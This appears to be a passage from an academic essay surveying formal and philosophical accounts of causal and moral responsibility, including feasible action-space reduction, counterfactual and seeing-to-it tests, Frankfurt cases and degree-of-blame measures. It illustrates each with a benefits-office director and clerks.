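Another approach is to measure how far one agent's move shrinks the options of another. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced this measure, known as FeAR, for agents moving around a grid. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, extended it to continuous movement. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

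FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V_actual is the size of the second agent's set of feasible actions after the first agent's actual move. V_expected is the size that set would have had if the first agent had made the normally expected move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*. They limit scores to between −1 and 1.

In one of George and colleagues' examples, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down. An action here is an acceleration in some direction, and an agent's feasible space is the set of actions that don't lead to a collision. The expected move is to continue at the same speed in the same direction. If we set each agent's feasible space at 100 when the other makes the expected move, the robot's U-turn reduces the pedestrian's space to 70, so the robot's score towards the pedestrian is (100 − 70)/100 = 0.3. By slowing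 down, the pedestrian increases the robot's space to 110 and scores (100 − 110)/100 = −0.1. George and colleagues call the robot's move assertive and the pedestrian's courteous.

The robot's score would be the same whatever the pedestrian did next. This makes it better than ResQu for measuring what a rule-writer does to a rule-applier, because the score doesn't depend on whether the rule-applier wanted to do anything else.

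Suppose the director writes a rule, when the expected move is to leave every decision to the clerk. For one late application, a rule enforced by software cuts the clerk's feasible actions from two to one, so the director scores 0.5. If we instead count complete rules for all four types, the number available to the clerk falls from sixteen to one, and the director scores 0.94. We can therefore compare directors only if we count the same kind of option for each.

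"Grant everything" and "refuse everything" get the same score because both leave the clerk with nothing to decide. To measure the director's effect on applicants, we can count the applicant's options and score each rule by the share it removes compared with "grant everything". Suppose an applicant can apply on time or late, with or without documents. All four ways of applying succeed under "grant everything". The deadline rule leaves two that succeed, so it scores 0.5, and "refuse everything" leaves none, so it scores 1.

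The score also depends on what counts as feasible. A director whose clerks are free to ignore the rule scores 0, because the clerks can still grant or refuse an application. George and colleagues allow users to treat violations of traffic rules as infeasible. If we treat departures from the office's rule the same way, this director scores 0.5 for a single application, and the score no longer distinguishes clerks who are free to ignore the rule from clerks who are bound by it. A director who requires two signatures also scores 0, because the clerk can still sign or decline, though the clerk can no longer grant the application alone.

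The choice of expected move can matter just as much. If a statute requires the director to set this exact deadline, setting it is the expected move, so the director scores 0 by definition. That score may be sensible for measuring blame, but the clerk has still lost an option. George and colleagues also assume that agents move simultaneously and leave sequences of actions to future work, but a rule may have been in force for years before a particular clerk applies it.

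FeAR can also miss restrictions that have more than one sufficient cause. In another of George and colleagues' examples, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third. The third agent has no feasible action left, but each of the other two scores 0, because replacing either one's move would still leave the other on course for a collision. The same would happen if a statute and the director's software each prevented clerks, on its own, from granting late applications.

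*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by replacing the moves of a whole group at once. In one scenario, a robot and a pedestrian each block the same two moves of another pedestrian, so neither has any effect alone, but they have a positive score as a group. For one late application at the benefits office, the legislature and the director would each score 0 alone but would score 0.5 as a group, because the clerk would have had both options if neither had acted.

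## Responsibility as having been able to prevent the outcome

Most of us would accept "I had no choice" as a defence from the bound clerk, whose software offered only "refuse", but not from the free clerk. According to the principle of alternative possibilities, which generalises this reaction, people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports that, until about fifty years earlier, both sides in debates about determinism and responsibility usually took the principle for granted.

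One argument that blame requires an alternative starts from the idea that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If we blame a clerk for refusing the late, documented application, we imply that the clerk ought not to have refused it, and therefore that the clerk was able not to. The argument doesn't extend to praise, because people who deserve praise have already done what they ought to do. In a simpler version, the blamed clerk asks, "What would you have had me do?" We can answer the free clerk but not the bound clerk.

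### A test for games with several moves

Yazdanpanah and colleagues turned the principle into something we can calculate. In their version for individuals, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent at some point had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives a procedure for finding such points when people move one at a time. To find where the clerk could guarantee a grant, the procedure starts with a list of the endings in which the office grants the application and works backwards. It adds a point where the clerk moves if at least one available move leads to something already on the list, and a point where somebody else moves only if every available move does. The clerk is responsible for a refusal if the path to it passed through a point on the list.

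In the signature variant, the clerk's list includes the point just after the director asks for one signature, because signing then secures the grant. It leaves out the point just after the director asks for two, because the supervisor could still decline, and the start, because the director might ask for two. A clerk who declines is therefore responsible for the refusal if the director asked for one signature, but not if the director asked for two. In the second case nobody is counterfactually responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

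The principle makes an alternative necessary for responsibility, whereas the test also makes the power to prevent the outcome sufficient. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) assumes that every player knows the whole game and freely chooses each move, which removes ignorance and compulsion as excuses. Even so, a clerk who rightly refuses a fraudulent application counts as responsible for the refusal, so the test can't be used to determine who deserves blame.

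The test also requires more than the ability to act differently. A clerk who declines to give the first of two signatures could have signed, but could not have prevented the refusal. The test is therefore closer to Peter van Inwagen's principle that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, explains that van Inwagen meant this principle to replace the original and survive the objections to it.

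### Before and after the event

Yazdanpanah and colleagues distinguish forward responsibility, which depends on who can prevent an outcome, from backward responsibility, which depends on who could have prevented one that has happened. In ordinary speech, forward responsibility usually involves a duty. Shi and Naumov mention a sea captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety. The formal notion requires only the ability to prevent the outcome, so a passenger who could prevent a collision would also have forward responsibility.

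In the signature variant, no single person has forward responsibility for a refusal before anyone moves, because no one can guarantee a grant alone. But if the director asks for two signatures, the clerk signs, and the supervisor declines, then the supervisor has backward responsibility for the refusal, acquired through the director's and the clerk's moves.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, prove a theorem that connects the two notions in games where players remember what they have seen and done. They state it for groups, but for one person it means that you can rule out an outcome from the start exactly when you would be backward responsible for it however it came about. For example, the free clerk would be backward responsible for a refusal whichever rule the director writes, and can plan from the start to grant the application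 regardless. The supervisor is backward responsible in only one of the three ways a refusal can happen, and so cannot rule out a refusal from the start.

### Moving first and moving last

Shi's main example shows that the order of moves can change who is responsible. In 1984, a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years without parole for murder. His attorney petitioned for clemency in 2014. Under the procedure at the time, the state's parole board moved first. It could deny the petition, which would keep Beach in prison, or recommend clemency, which the governor could then grant or refuse.

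Suppose the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because granting clemency would have freed him. The Board is not responsible, because it could not have guaranteed his release. If the Governor grants clemency instead, both are responsible for the release, since either could have prevented it.

Now suppose the Governor moves first and refuses. Beach stays in prison as before, but the Governor is no longer responsible, because the Board might have denied the petition even if the Governor had approved it. In this order, the Board would be responsible if it denied a petition the Governor had approved.

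Shi and Naumov point out that a description of the game as a single simultaneous choice would miss this difference. Both procedures give the same table:

| | Governor in favour | Governor against |
|---|---|---|
| Board in favour | Released | Stays in prison |
| Board against | Stays in prison | Stays in prison |

The order can reasonably matter, because whoever moves last knows that the decision is now theirs. But the test seems to give the order too much weight. A Governor who moves first may know that the Board wants to free Beach. Under the test, this Governor can refuse early and avoid responsibility only because the Board could have said no.

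### Holding other people's choices fixed

Baier and colleagues divide backward responsibility into two kinds to handle cases like this. Strategic backward responsibility is close to the test above, but the preventing strategy must work in every situation the agent couldn't distinguish from the actual one. Maisy isn't responsible in this sense because she didn't know the safe's combination.

An agent has causal backward responsibility for an outcome if a different strategy would have avoided it, given the strategies everyone else actually used. What the agent knew doesn't matter. The Governor who refuses first is causally responsible if the Board would have agreed to free Beach, but not if the Board would have denied the petition. Baier and colleagues prove that, when they translate a standard causal model into a game, causal responsibility is the same as being a "but-for" cause, meaning that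 the outcome would not have happened without what the agent did.

Their example of a firing squad shows the difference between the two kinds of responsibility. Ten marksmen know that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, but not which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet is causally responsible, because the prisoner would have lived if that marksman had held fire. No single marksman is strategically responsible, because none of them knew that holding fire would save the prisoner.

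Causal responsibility also depends on how other people would have reacted. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into someone's coffee, an assassin then adds poison, and the person survives. If the assassin would have added the poison anyway, the bodyguard is causally responsible for the person's survival. But suppose the assassin is the bodyguard's friend and added the poison only because the antidote was already there, to make the bodyguard look important. Then the person would have survived without the antidote, so the bodyguard is not causally responsible. An observer would see the same events in both cases. Shi raises a similar worry about definitions that rely on people's plans, because we often can't observe what someone would have done at a point they never reached.

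### The director above two clerks

The next table shows who is responsible for refusing the late, documented application. In every row the director has written "refuse late applications".

| Clerk | Strategically responsible | Causally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Bound clerk | Director | Director |
| Free clerk who would follow any rule | Clerk | Director and clerk |
| Free clerk who would refuse under any rule | Clerk | Clerk |

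Here, the director is strategically responsible when they control the outcome, which they do if the clerk is bound but not if the clerk is free. The director is therefore responsible in the first row but not in the other two, even though they wrote the same rule and the applicant got the same letter in all three. The only difference in what people could do is that the free clerk had a "grant" button, which nobody pressed.

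Giving a subordinate the power to override a rule sometimes seems to clear the person who wrote it. In December 2014, the Montana House received a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. The Board had already made clear that it would deny Beach's petition, and the Governor had expressed support for the petition. The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor freed Beach that November. If the Governor had used the new power to look at the case afresh and left Beach in prison, it would have been odd to keep blaming the Board, since its opinion could no longer prevent Beach's release.

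But suppose the clerks at the benefits office are bound to refuse late applications, and they refuse 1,000. The director then adds a "grant" button and changes nothing else, and the clerks refuse the next 1,000 as well. On the strategic test, all the responsibility has passed from the director to the clerks, although applicants are no better off. A director who understood the test might add the button just to shift the responsibility.

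It seems better to say that an unused override makes the clerk responsible along with the director. Causal responsibility gives this answer if the clerks would have followed a kinder rule. A looser version of the strategic test, which requires reliable prevention instead of a guarantee, also gives it if the clerks nearly always follow the rule.

Both of these repairs make the director's responsibility depend on how the clerks would have behaved. I​n one respect this is sensible.

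A director helps prevent unfair refusals by giving clerks time to read each file and supporting them when they depart from the rule. Moving a button does little to prevent them if the director allows two minutes a file and reprimands anyone who presses "grant". The bottom row of the table is awkward because if the clerks are so harsh that they would have refused under any rule, the director who wrote a bad rule is not causally responsible for the refusal. Perhaps we should blame that director for writing the rule rather than for this applicant's result.

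### Responsibility for seeing to it

Under a rival test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it made that outcome certain, whether or not it could have prevented it. Shi and Naumov give the example of an athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympics. She makes it certain that she won't win a gold medal, but she could not have guaranteed winning one, so she is not counterfactually responsible for not winning.

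In *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2023) compare the tests for games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. Their seeing-to-it test follows the deliberative stit operator, so the agent's action must guarantee an outcome that was not already guaranteed. They illustrate it with a pollution example from Joseph Halpern, in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company is responsible depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

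| Lethal amount | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | Neither |
| 80 kg | A | A |
| 50 kg | Neither | A and B |

If the lethal amount is 120 kilograms, either company could have saved the fish by holding back, but neither dumped enough to kill them alone. If it is 50 kilograms, each dumped enough to kill them alone, so neither could have saved them by holding back. Someone seems responsible in both cases, so using only one of these tests would be a mistake.

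Naumov and Tao also consider what the agents know. In a firing squad where every rifle is live and the shooters fire together, each shooter sees to the prisoner's death, though none could have prevented it. If one rifle holds a blank and nobody knows which, no shooter knows that their own shot will kill, and neither test makes any individual responsible, because both require certainty. This seems too lenient, since each shooter knew that their rifle was probably live.

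The two tests are related, but only in one direction. Write CFₐφ for "agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ" and STₐφ for "agent a sees to φ". Naumov and Tao prove that:

CFₐφ is equivalent to φ ∧ STₐ¬STₐ¬φ

In words, φ happened and the agent saw to it that they did not prevent it. Suppose φ is the refusal. When the free clerk refuses, the clerk has not seen to a grant, and this was the clerk's own doing because the clerk could have seen to one. The bound clerk has not seen to a grant either, but this was not the clerk's doing because it was certain from the start. Belnap and Perloff called the free clerk's kind of not-doing "refraining".

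The reverse is impossible, because no formula built from counterfactual responsibility and prior knowledge can express that an agent saw to a result. The proof uses two games with a single player, Alice, who has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Action *a* always produces a particular result, and *c* produces it only by chance. In one game *b* works like *a*, and in the other it works like *c*. If Alice chooses *b* and the result occurs, she saw to it in the first game, but it happened by chance in the second. She had no action in either game that would certainly have prevented the result, so she is not counterfactually responsible in either. Naumov and Tao show that every formula built from counterfactual responsibility and prior knowledge has the same truth value in both games, even though Alice saw to the result in only one of them.

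Shi and Naumov found that this relationship does not hold when people take turns, partly because seeing to something is harder to define in that setting. Suppose a doctor leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and gives a certain cure on the seventh. The last action makes recovery certain, but the patient could have died on any of the earlier days, so it would be odd to praise the doctor for ensuring the recovery. Shi therefore counts an agent as responsible for seeing to an outcome only if the agent could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and personally removed the last chance of a different outcome. Under this definition, neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. One of Shi and Naumov's proofs uses a game in which no player can guarantee the outcome, or its absence, from the start, so nobody can be responsible for seeing to either.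 On one path through the game, however, a player still passes up a chance to prevent the outcome.

For the director and the two clerks, Shi's definition gives the same answers as the strategic test, so it would not solve the problem of the unused override. In the signature variant, the answers differ:

| How the refusal happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
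| One signature needed, clerk declines | Clerk | Clerk |
| Two needed, clerk declines | Nobody | Clerk |
| Two needed, clerk signs, supervisor declines | Supervisor | Nobody |

The middle row supports the seeing-to-it test, because the clerk did make the refusal certain. The bottom row counts against it, since it seems strange that the supervisor should escape responsibility because of an option the director didn't take. Under the test, the supervisor doesn't see to the refusal, because the director could have asked for one signature at the start and left the supervisor with no say. The Governor who refuses after the Board's recommendation is in almost the same position, but does see to Beach staying in prison, because no earlier move could have bypassed the Governor.

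### Frankfurt's counterexample

Shi credits the principle of alternative possibilities to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as do Naumov and Tao. Frankfurt named and stated the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), but only to argue that it is false. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that he saw "many exceptions and limitations" to it, which understates his rejection. If Frankfurt was right, a test based on the principle may measure power well enough but will clear some people who are morally responsible.

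Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones into forgetting his decision, he is not responsible for what he does. But if he acts entirely on his original decision, the threat doesn't seem to reduce his responsibility, even though it would have been enough to make him do it.

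Someone could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will force him to decide in favour of it, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Frankfurt let readers choose whichever method they thought would remove Jones's alternatives. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black does nothing.

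Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed. Frankfurt explains that Black's presence had nothing to do with why Jones acted, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. In more familiar examples, such as hypnosis, whatever removes a person's alternatives also makes them act, so we can easily think that the lack of alternatives excuses them.

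Suppose the director, like Black, can make the clerk decide either way, and is ready to step in if the clerk is about to grant the application. The clerk reads the file, decides to refuse and does so, while the director only watches. On the formal test, the director is responsible for the refusal and the clerk is not. This may be right about the director, but the clerk behaved just like the free clerk and seems to deserve the same blame.

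Frankfurt proposed a different principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, a bound clerk who dislikes the rule and presses "refuse" because it is the only button has an excuse, but one who presses it because refusing seems right may not. Frankfurt added that even people who wanted to do something are not responsible if they did it only for lack of an alternative. So a clerk who agrees with the rule in general, but confirms refusals all day without thinking because the screen offers nothing else, still has an excuse.

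### Actions, omissions and outcomes

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza extended Frankfurt's argument from actions to outcomes. In an example that Whiteley describes, Elizabeth launches a missile at Washington for her own evil reasons. If she hadn't, a device in her brain would have made her launch one. Fischer and Ravizza hold her responsible for the bombing of Washington, though she could not have prevented it. The example is a counterexample to van Inwagen's principle, so it challenges the formal test more directly than Frankfurt's own case does.

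They gave a different answer about failures to act. John, a strong swimmer, sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, the child will drown a second later, before anyone could reach them. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* argues that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for deciding not to try. On this view, a person must have had an alternative to be responsible for an omission, but not to be responsible for an action.

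This asymmetry is hard to apply to the benefits office, because the same click both refuses an application and fails to grant it. A bound clerk who willingly confirms might be responsible for refusing the applicant but not for failing to help them. Declining to sign looks more like an omission, so a clerk in the signature variant would have a better excuse than one who presses "refuse", even if neither could have secured a grant. I doubt the design of a form should affect blame this much.

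### Replies to Frankfurt

Some defenders of the principle argue that Jones did have an alternative. He could not have avoided making the decision, but he could have avoided making it *on his own*, because Black might have had to force him. Fischer called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". The usual objection is that they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled Jones's decision, and it is unclear how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he did freely.

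For the willing bound clerk, the flicker is the possibility of confirming the refusal reluctantly. John Locke described a similar case in which a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he could not have avoided staying but could have protested or tried to leave, so he is responsible only for agreeing to stay. Likewise, the clerk would be responsible for agreeing with the refusal but not for the refusal itself. The result is the same in a matrix whose worlds record the clerk's attitude. The clerk controls whether the refusal is willing or reluctant, but the applicant gets nothing either way.

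The dilemma defence starts from Black's need for some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested a twitch that has always come before one of the two decisions. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined what Jones would do, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, explains that defenders of the principle therefore accuse Frankfurt's supporters of begging the question when they assume that Jones is responsible even though his decision was determined.

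Fischer responds by dropping that assumption. Even if a determined Jones is not responsible, Black can't be the reason, because Black never did anything. So removing someone's alternatives does not by itself remove their responsibility. Derk Pereboom instead designed a case without a prior sign that determines the decision. Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might claim it. A device will force him to claim the deduction if such a reason occurs to him, but none does, and he claims it without being forced. Because the device responds to a reason Joe would need before he could decide differently, it doesn't have to predict his decision. This avoids the simplest form of the dilemma, although critics dispute whether Joe lacks a relevant alternative.

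The dilemma has less force in the benefits office, because the bound clerk's software prevents a grant whatever the clerk thinks, without predicting anything. If the dilemma defence succeeds and the principle holds, the willing clerk is not responsible for an unavoidable refusal, however much the clerk approved of it. Most defenders of the principle would still blame people who helped to remove their own alternatives, such as a man who willingly gets drunk and then can't help punching someone. By the same reasoning, a clerk who had campaigned for the software could be responsible for refusals that it later made unavoidable.

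In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez makes the more basic objection that nothing could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid performing. If Black took over, the result would not be an action of Jones's. In the office example, this suggests that the bound clerk's unavoidable click is not really the clerk's action, which is hard to accept when the clerk reads the file, agrees with the rule and presses the button.

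### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza accept that responsibility requires control, but not the kind that requires alternatives. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, calls control that involves real alternatives *regulative control*. People have *guidance control* when they guide their behaviour as free agents do, whether or not they could have behaved differently. Their example is a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. Sally steers right, and the instructor, who would have turned the car right if she hadn't, lets her. Sally guides the car to the right but has no regulative control over whether it goes there.

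In their account, guidance control depends on whether the process that actually produced the action responds to reasons. Jones has it if, without Black there to interfere, the same way of deliberating would have led him to choose differently given strong enough reasons. Whiteley argues that an early version of the account was too weak because it required only a single possible reason for which the agent would have acted differently. A clerk who would refuse every late applicant except one who offered a million pounds would meet that requirement, even though illness, poverty or a mistake by the office would not change the clerk's decision. Whiteley suggests limiting which reasons count.

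Measures based on option sets, from counting options to the strategies in the formal test, can detect regulative control but not guidance control. To tell whether a willing bound clerk had guidance control, we need to know how the clerk reached the decision. Suppose the clerk read the file, confirmed the refusal because they thought the deadline should stand, and would have wanted to grant the application if the applicant had been in hospital. This clerk plausibly had guidance control over confirming the refusal and can be responsible for doing so. A clerk who confirmed it without reading the file, because there was only one button, lacked guidance control.

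It is less clear that the willing clerk guided the refusal itself. The instructor's controls stayed idle while Sally steered, but the clerk's software removed the "grant" button before the clerk opened the file. Sally would be in a similar position if her steering wheel could only turn right. Even if she were glad to turn it, it would be strange to give her full credit for the car's direction. The software would be closer to the instructor's controls if it showed both buttons and blocked a grant only when the clerk tried to make one. A clerk who weighed up the file and pressed "refuse" in that version would have guided the refusal as fully as the free clerk did, despite having no more power to prevent it than the bound clerk.

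## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Counterfactual responsibility is all or nothing, since a person either could have prevented the refusal or couldn't. This is awkward when several people contributed to the refusal. A director who writes a bad rule and a clerk who applies it may both deserve some blame, and perhaps not the same amount. One way to measure degrees of responsibility is to count how many other people would have had to act differently before this person's act would have made the difference.

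### Counting the other changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this idea into a number using structural causal models. A model of this kind consists of variables and equations. Background facts fix the values of some variables, and every other variable has an equation that gives its value. For the late, documented application, we need only the director's rule, the clerk's decision and the outcome. If the clerk follows whatever rule the director writes, the equations are:

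decision = what the rule requires

outcome = decision

To find out what would have happened if the clerk had granted the application, we delete the clerk's equation, set the decision to "grant" and solve the other equations again. This is called an intervention. It changes the outcome but leaves the rule as it was.

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as:

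degree = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change to make the outcome depend on the act. Those changes must not prevent the outcome by themselves. If no such set of changes exists, the degree of responsibility is 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and the winner gets all eleven votes. Five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before one voter's switch could reverse it. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0.

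These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 for the six winning voters and 11/6 for the eleven unanimous voters. A degree of 1 means that the act was decisive, but others may also be responsible.

The measure works fairly well when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. If a statute and the director's software each prevent clerks from granting late applications, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whereas feasible action-space reduction gave each a score of 0. The measure also assigns some responsibility where the counterfactual test left a gap. When the director asks for two signatures and the clerk declines, the clerk's degree is 1 if the supervisor would have signed and 1/2 if the supervisor would have declined.

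However, the degree of responsibility depends on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of two voters on the winning side, one with 1,000 votes and the other with one. If the large voter may split those votes, a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive, so the small voter's degree is 1/2. If the large voter has to cast all 1,000 votes together, the single vote can never be decisive, so the small voter's degree is 0.

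The bound clerk raises a similar problem. The equations above describe both the bound clerk and the obedient free clerk, since both do what the rule requires. If we may set the decision to "grant", both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out what else an agent could have done. To give the bound clerk a degree of 0, we have to exclude "grant" from the model, which means working out the clerk's options before we apply the definition.

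### Beliefs and costs

An agent's act can be decisive even if the agent had no reason to expect it to be. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten with one live bullet, the marksman who has the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

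Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also took into account what the alternatives would have cost. They compare the agent's act with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (P(outcome if act) − P(outcome if alternative)) × (N − extra cost of alternative) / N

The difference in probability counts as 0 if the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative was no more costly. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest score that any alternative gives. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes costs matter less. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made the greatest possible difference to whether Tom died, but the cost of saving Tom can reduce Bob's blameworthiness almost to 0.

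The next table applies the formula to a refusal at the benefits office, with N set at 10.

| Person | Difference in probability | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound clerk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free clerk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Free clerk who would get a reprimand for granting | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Clerk who declines when the supervisor signs half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Director whose free clerks follow any rule 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

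This seems closer to ordinary judgements than any yes-or-no test. The director can no longer escape blame on the grounds that a clerk might have disobeyed, and a clerk who faced a reprimand has a partial excuse.

The probabilities can be those the agent should have had, rather than those the agent did have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the former for a drunk driver who was sure of getting home safely, or a lazy doctor who hadn't read the warning about a drug. Under this approach, a director who never asked what clerks do with the rules could not plead ignorance.

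The formula is less satisfactory for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen whose fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. If each justifiably expects the others to overfish, each can think that holding back would achieve almost nothing. Each one's degree of blameworthiness may then be tiny, although together they could easily have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then dividing that blameworthiness among them, but leave open how to do so.

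### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees avoid this result by asking whether people could have avoided *contributing* to the outcome, even if they couldn't have prevented it. On their account, a person is responsible only if they chose autonomously, their choice was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

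Their test for a causal factor is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it belongs to some set of actual acts that together guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without it. Suppose three walkers lift a tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. Any two of the lifts form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set because one lift alone would not be enough. So all three walkers are causal factors, although no single walker was needed.

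Braham and van Hees measure the opportunity to do otherwise by a strategy's avoidance potential, the number of ways the others might plausibly act in which the strategy would not be a causal factor in the outcome. People are responsible if they were a causal factor and had an eligible strategy, one we could reasonably demand, with a higher avoidance potential than the one they chose. A driver who hands over a car at gunpoint may contribute to the bank robbery that follows, but we can't reasonably demand that the driver risk death by refusing.

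In one example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and each shot is enough to kill. The second sniper was going to shoot whatever happened, so the first could not have saved the victim. But the first could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire, and is therefore responsible. If the first sniper knew all this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives that sniper a score of 0, which is hard to accept.

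*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) combines the two approaches, arguing that people should first minimise the probability of the bad outcome, and only then the probability that they cause it. The order matters because the two aims can conflict. A surgeon who leaves an operation to a clumsier colleague is less likely to cause the patient's death, but makes the death more likely. Beckers wants a definition that AI systems could apply, and treats any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. In the benefits office, this assumption would attribute too much control, because the bound clerk's software also runs correctly.

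How much we can reasonably demand of people may determine whether anyone is responsible at all. Braham and van Hees discuss a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They will do so only if majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different claim and so opposes the sacrifice, but every claim gets two of the three votes and the sacrifice goes ahead. All three workers are responsible if we can reasonably demand that people vote against their beliefs, because each could have voted "no" throughout. Otherwise, none of them is. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove a result about which procedures without a dictator can avoid outcomes for which no one is responsible.

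Braham and van Hees's account makes both the director and the obedient free clerk responsible, provided that obedience is plausible and both had eligible alternatives. The rule and the clerk's strategy of following it together guarantee a refusal, but neither does so alone. Braham and van Hees do not say how much responsibility each person bears.

But when NESS is applied to strategies, people who did nothing can also count as causes. In one of their examples, an assassin poisons the victim in the morning. A second assassin, who planned to shoot the victim that afternoon if there was no sign of poisoning, never fires. The second assassin's plan guaranteed the victim's death, so it makes the second assassin a cause under the test. Similarly, a supervisor who planned to decline anything the clerk signed would be a cause of the refusal even if the clerk declined the file and it never reached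 the supervisor.

Braham and van Hees think the solution is to test the actions people actually took instead of their conditional plans. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) sketches a version that tests each decision made on the way to the outcome. The supervisor made no decision, so the supervisor is not a cause under this version. Unfortunately, neither is the director whose free clerk follows any rule. The clerk's decision to refuse alone guaranteed the refusal, so the director's rule is not a necessary part of any sufficient set.

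### Holding a habit fixed or letting it vary

Whether the director's rule made a difference therefore depends on what we hold fixed about the free clerk.

| What we hold fixed | Would a kinder rule have prevented the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The clerk's habit of following rules | Yes |
| The clerk's click on "refuse" | No |
| Nothing | Possibly, but there is no guarantee |

Chockler and Halpern's measure can hold the habit fixed, because the habit is one of the model's equations. Changing the rule then changes the clerk's decision and the outcome. Changing the decision directly also changes the outcome, so the rule and the clerk's act each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The strategic test allows the habit to vary, so it assigns the director no responsibility.

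Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain why it matters whether we hold an action or a policy fixed. These processes model several agents who each act on limited information over a series of steps. An agent's policy determines how it acts given its information state, which is whatever it bases its decisions on. We can change a single action without changing any policy, but changing a policy also changes what the agent would do in other situations.

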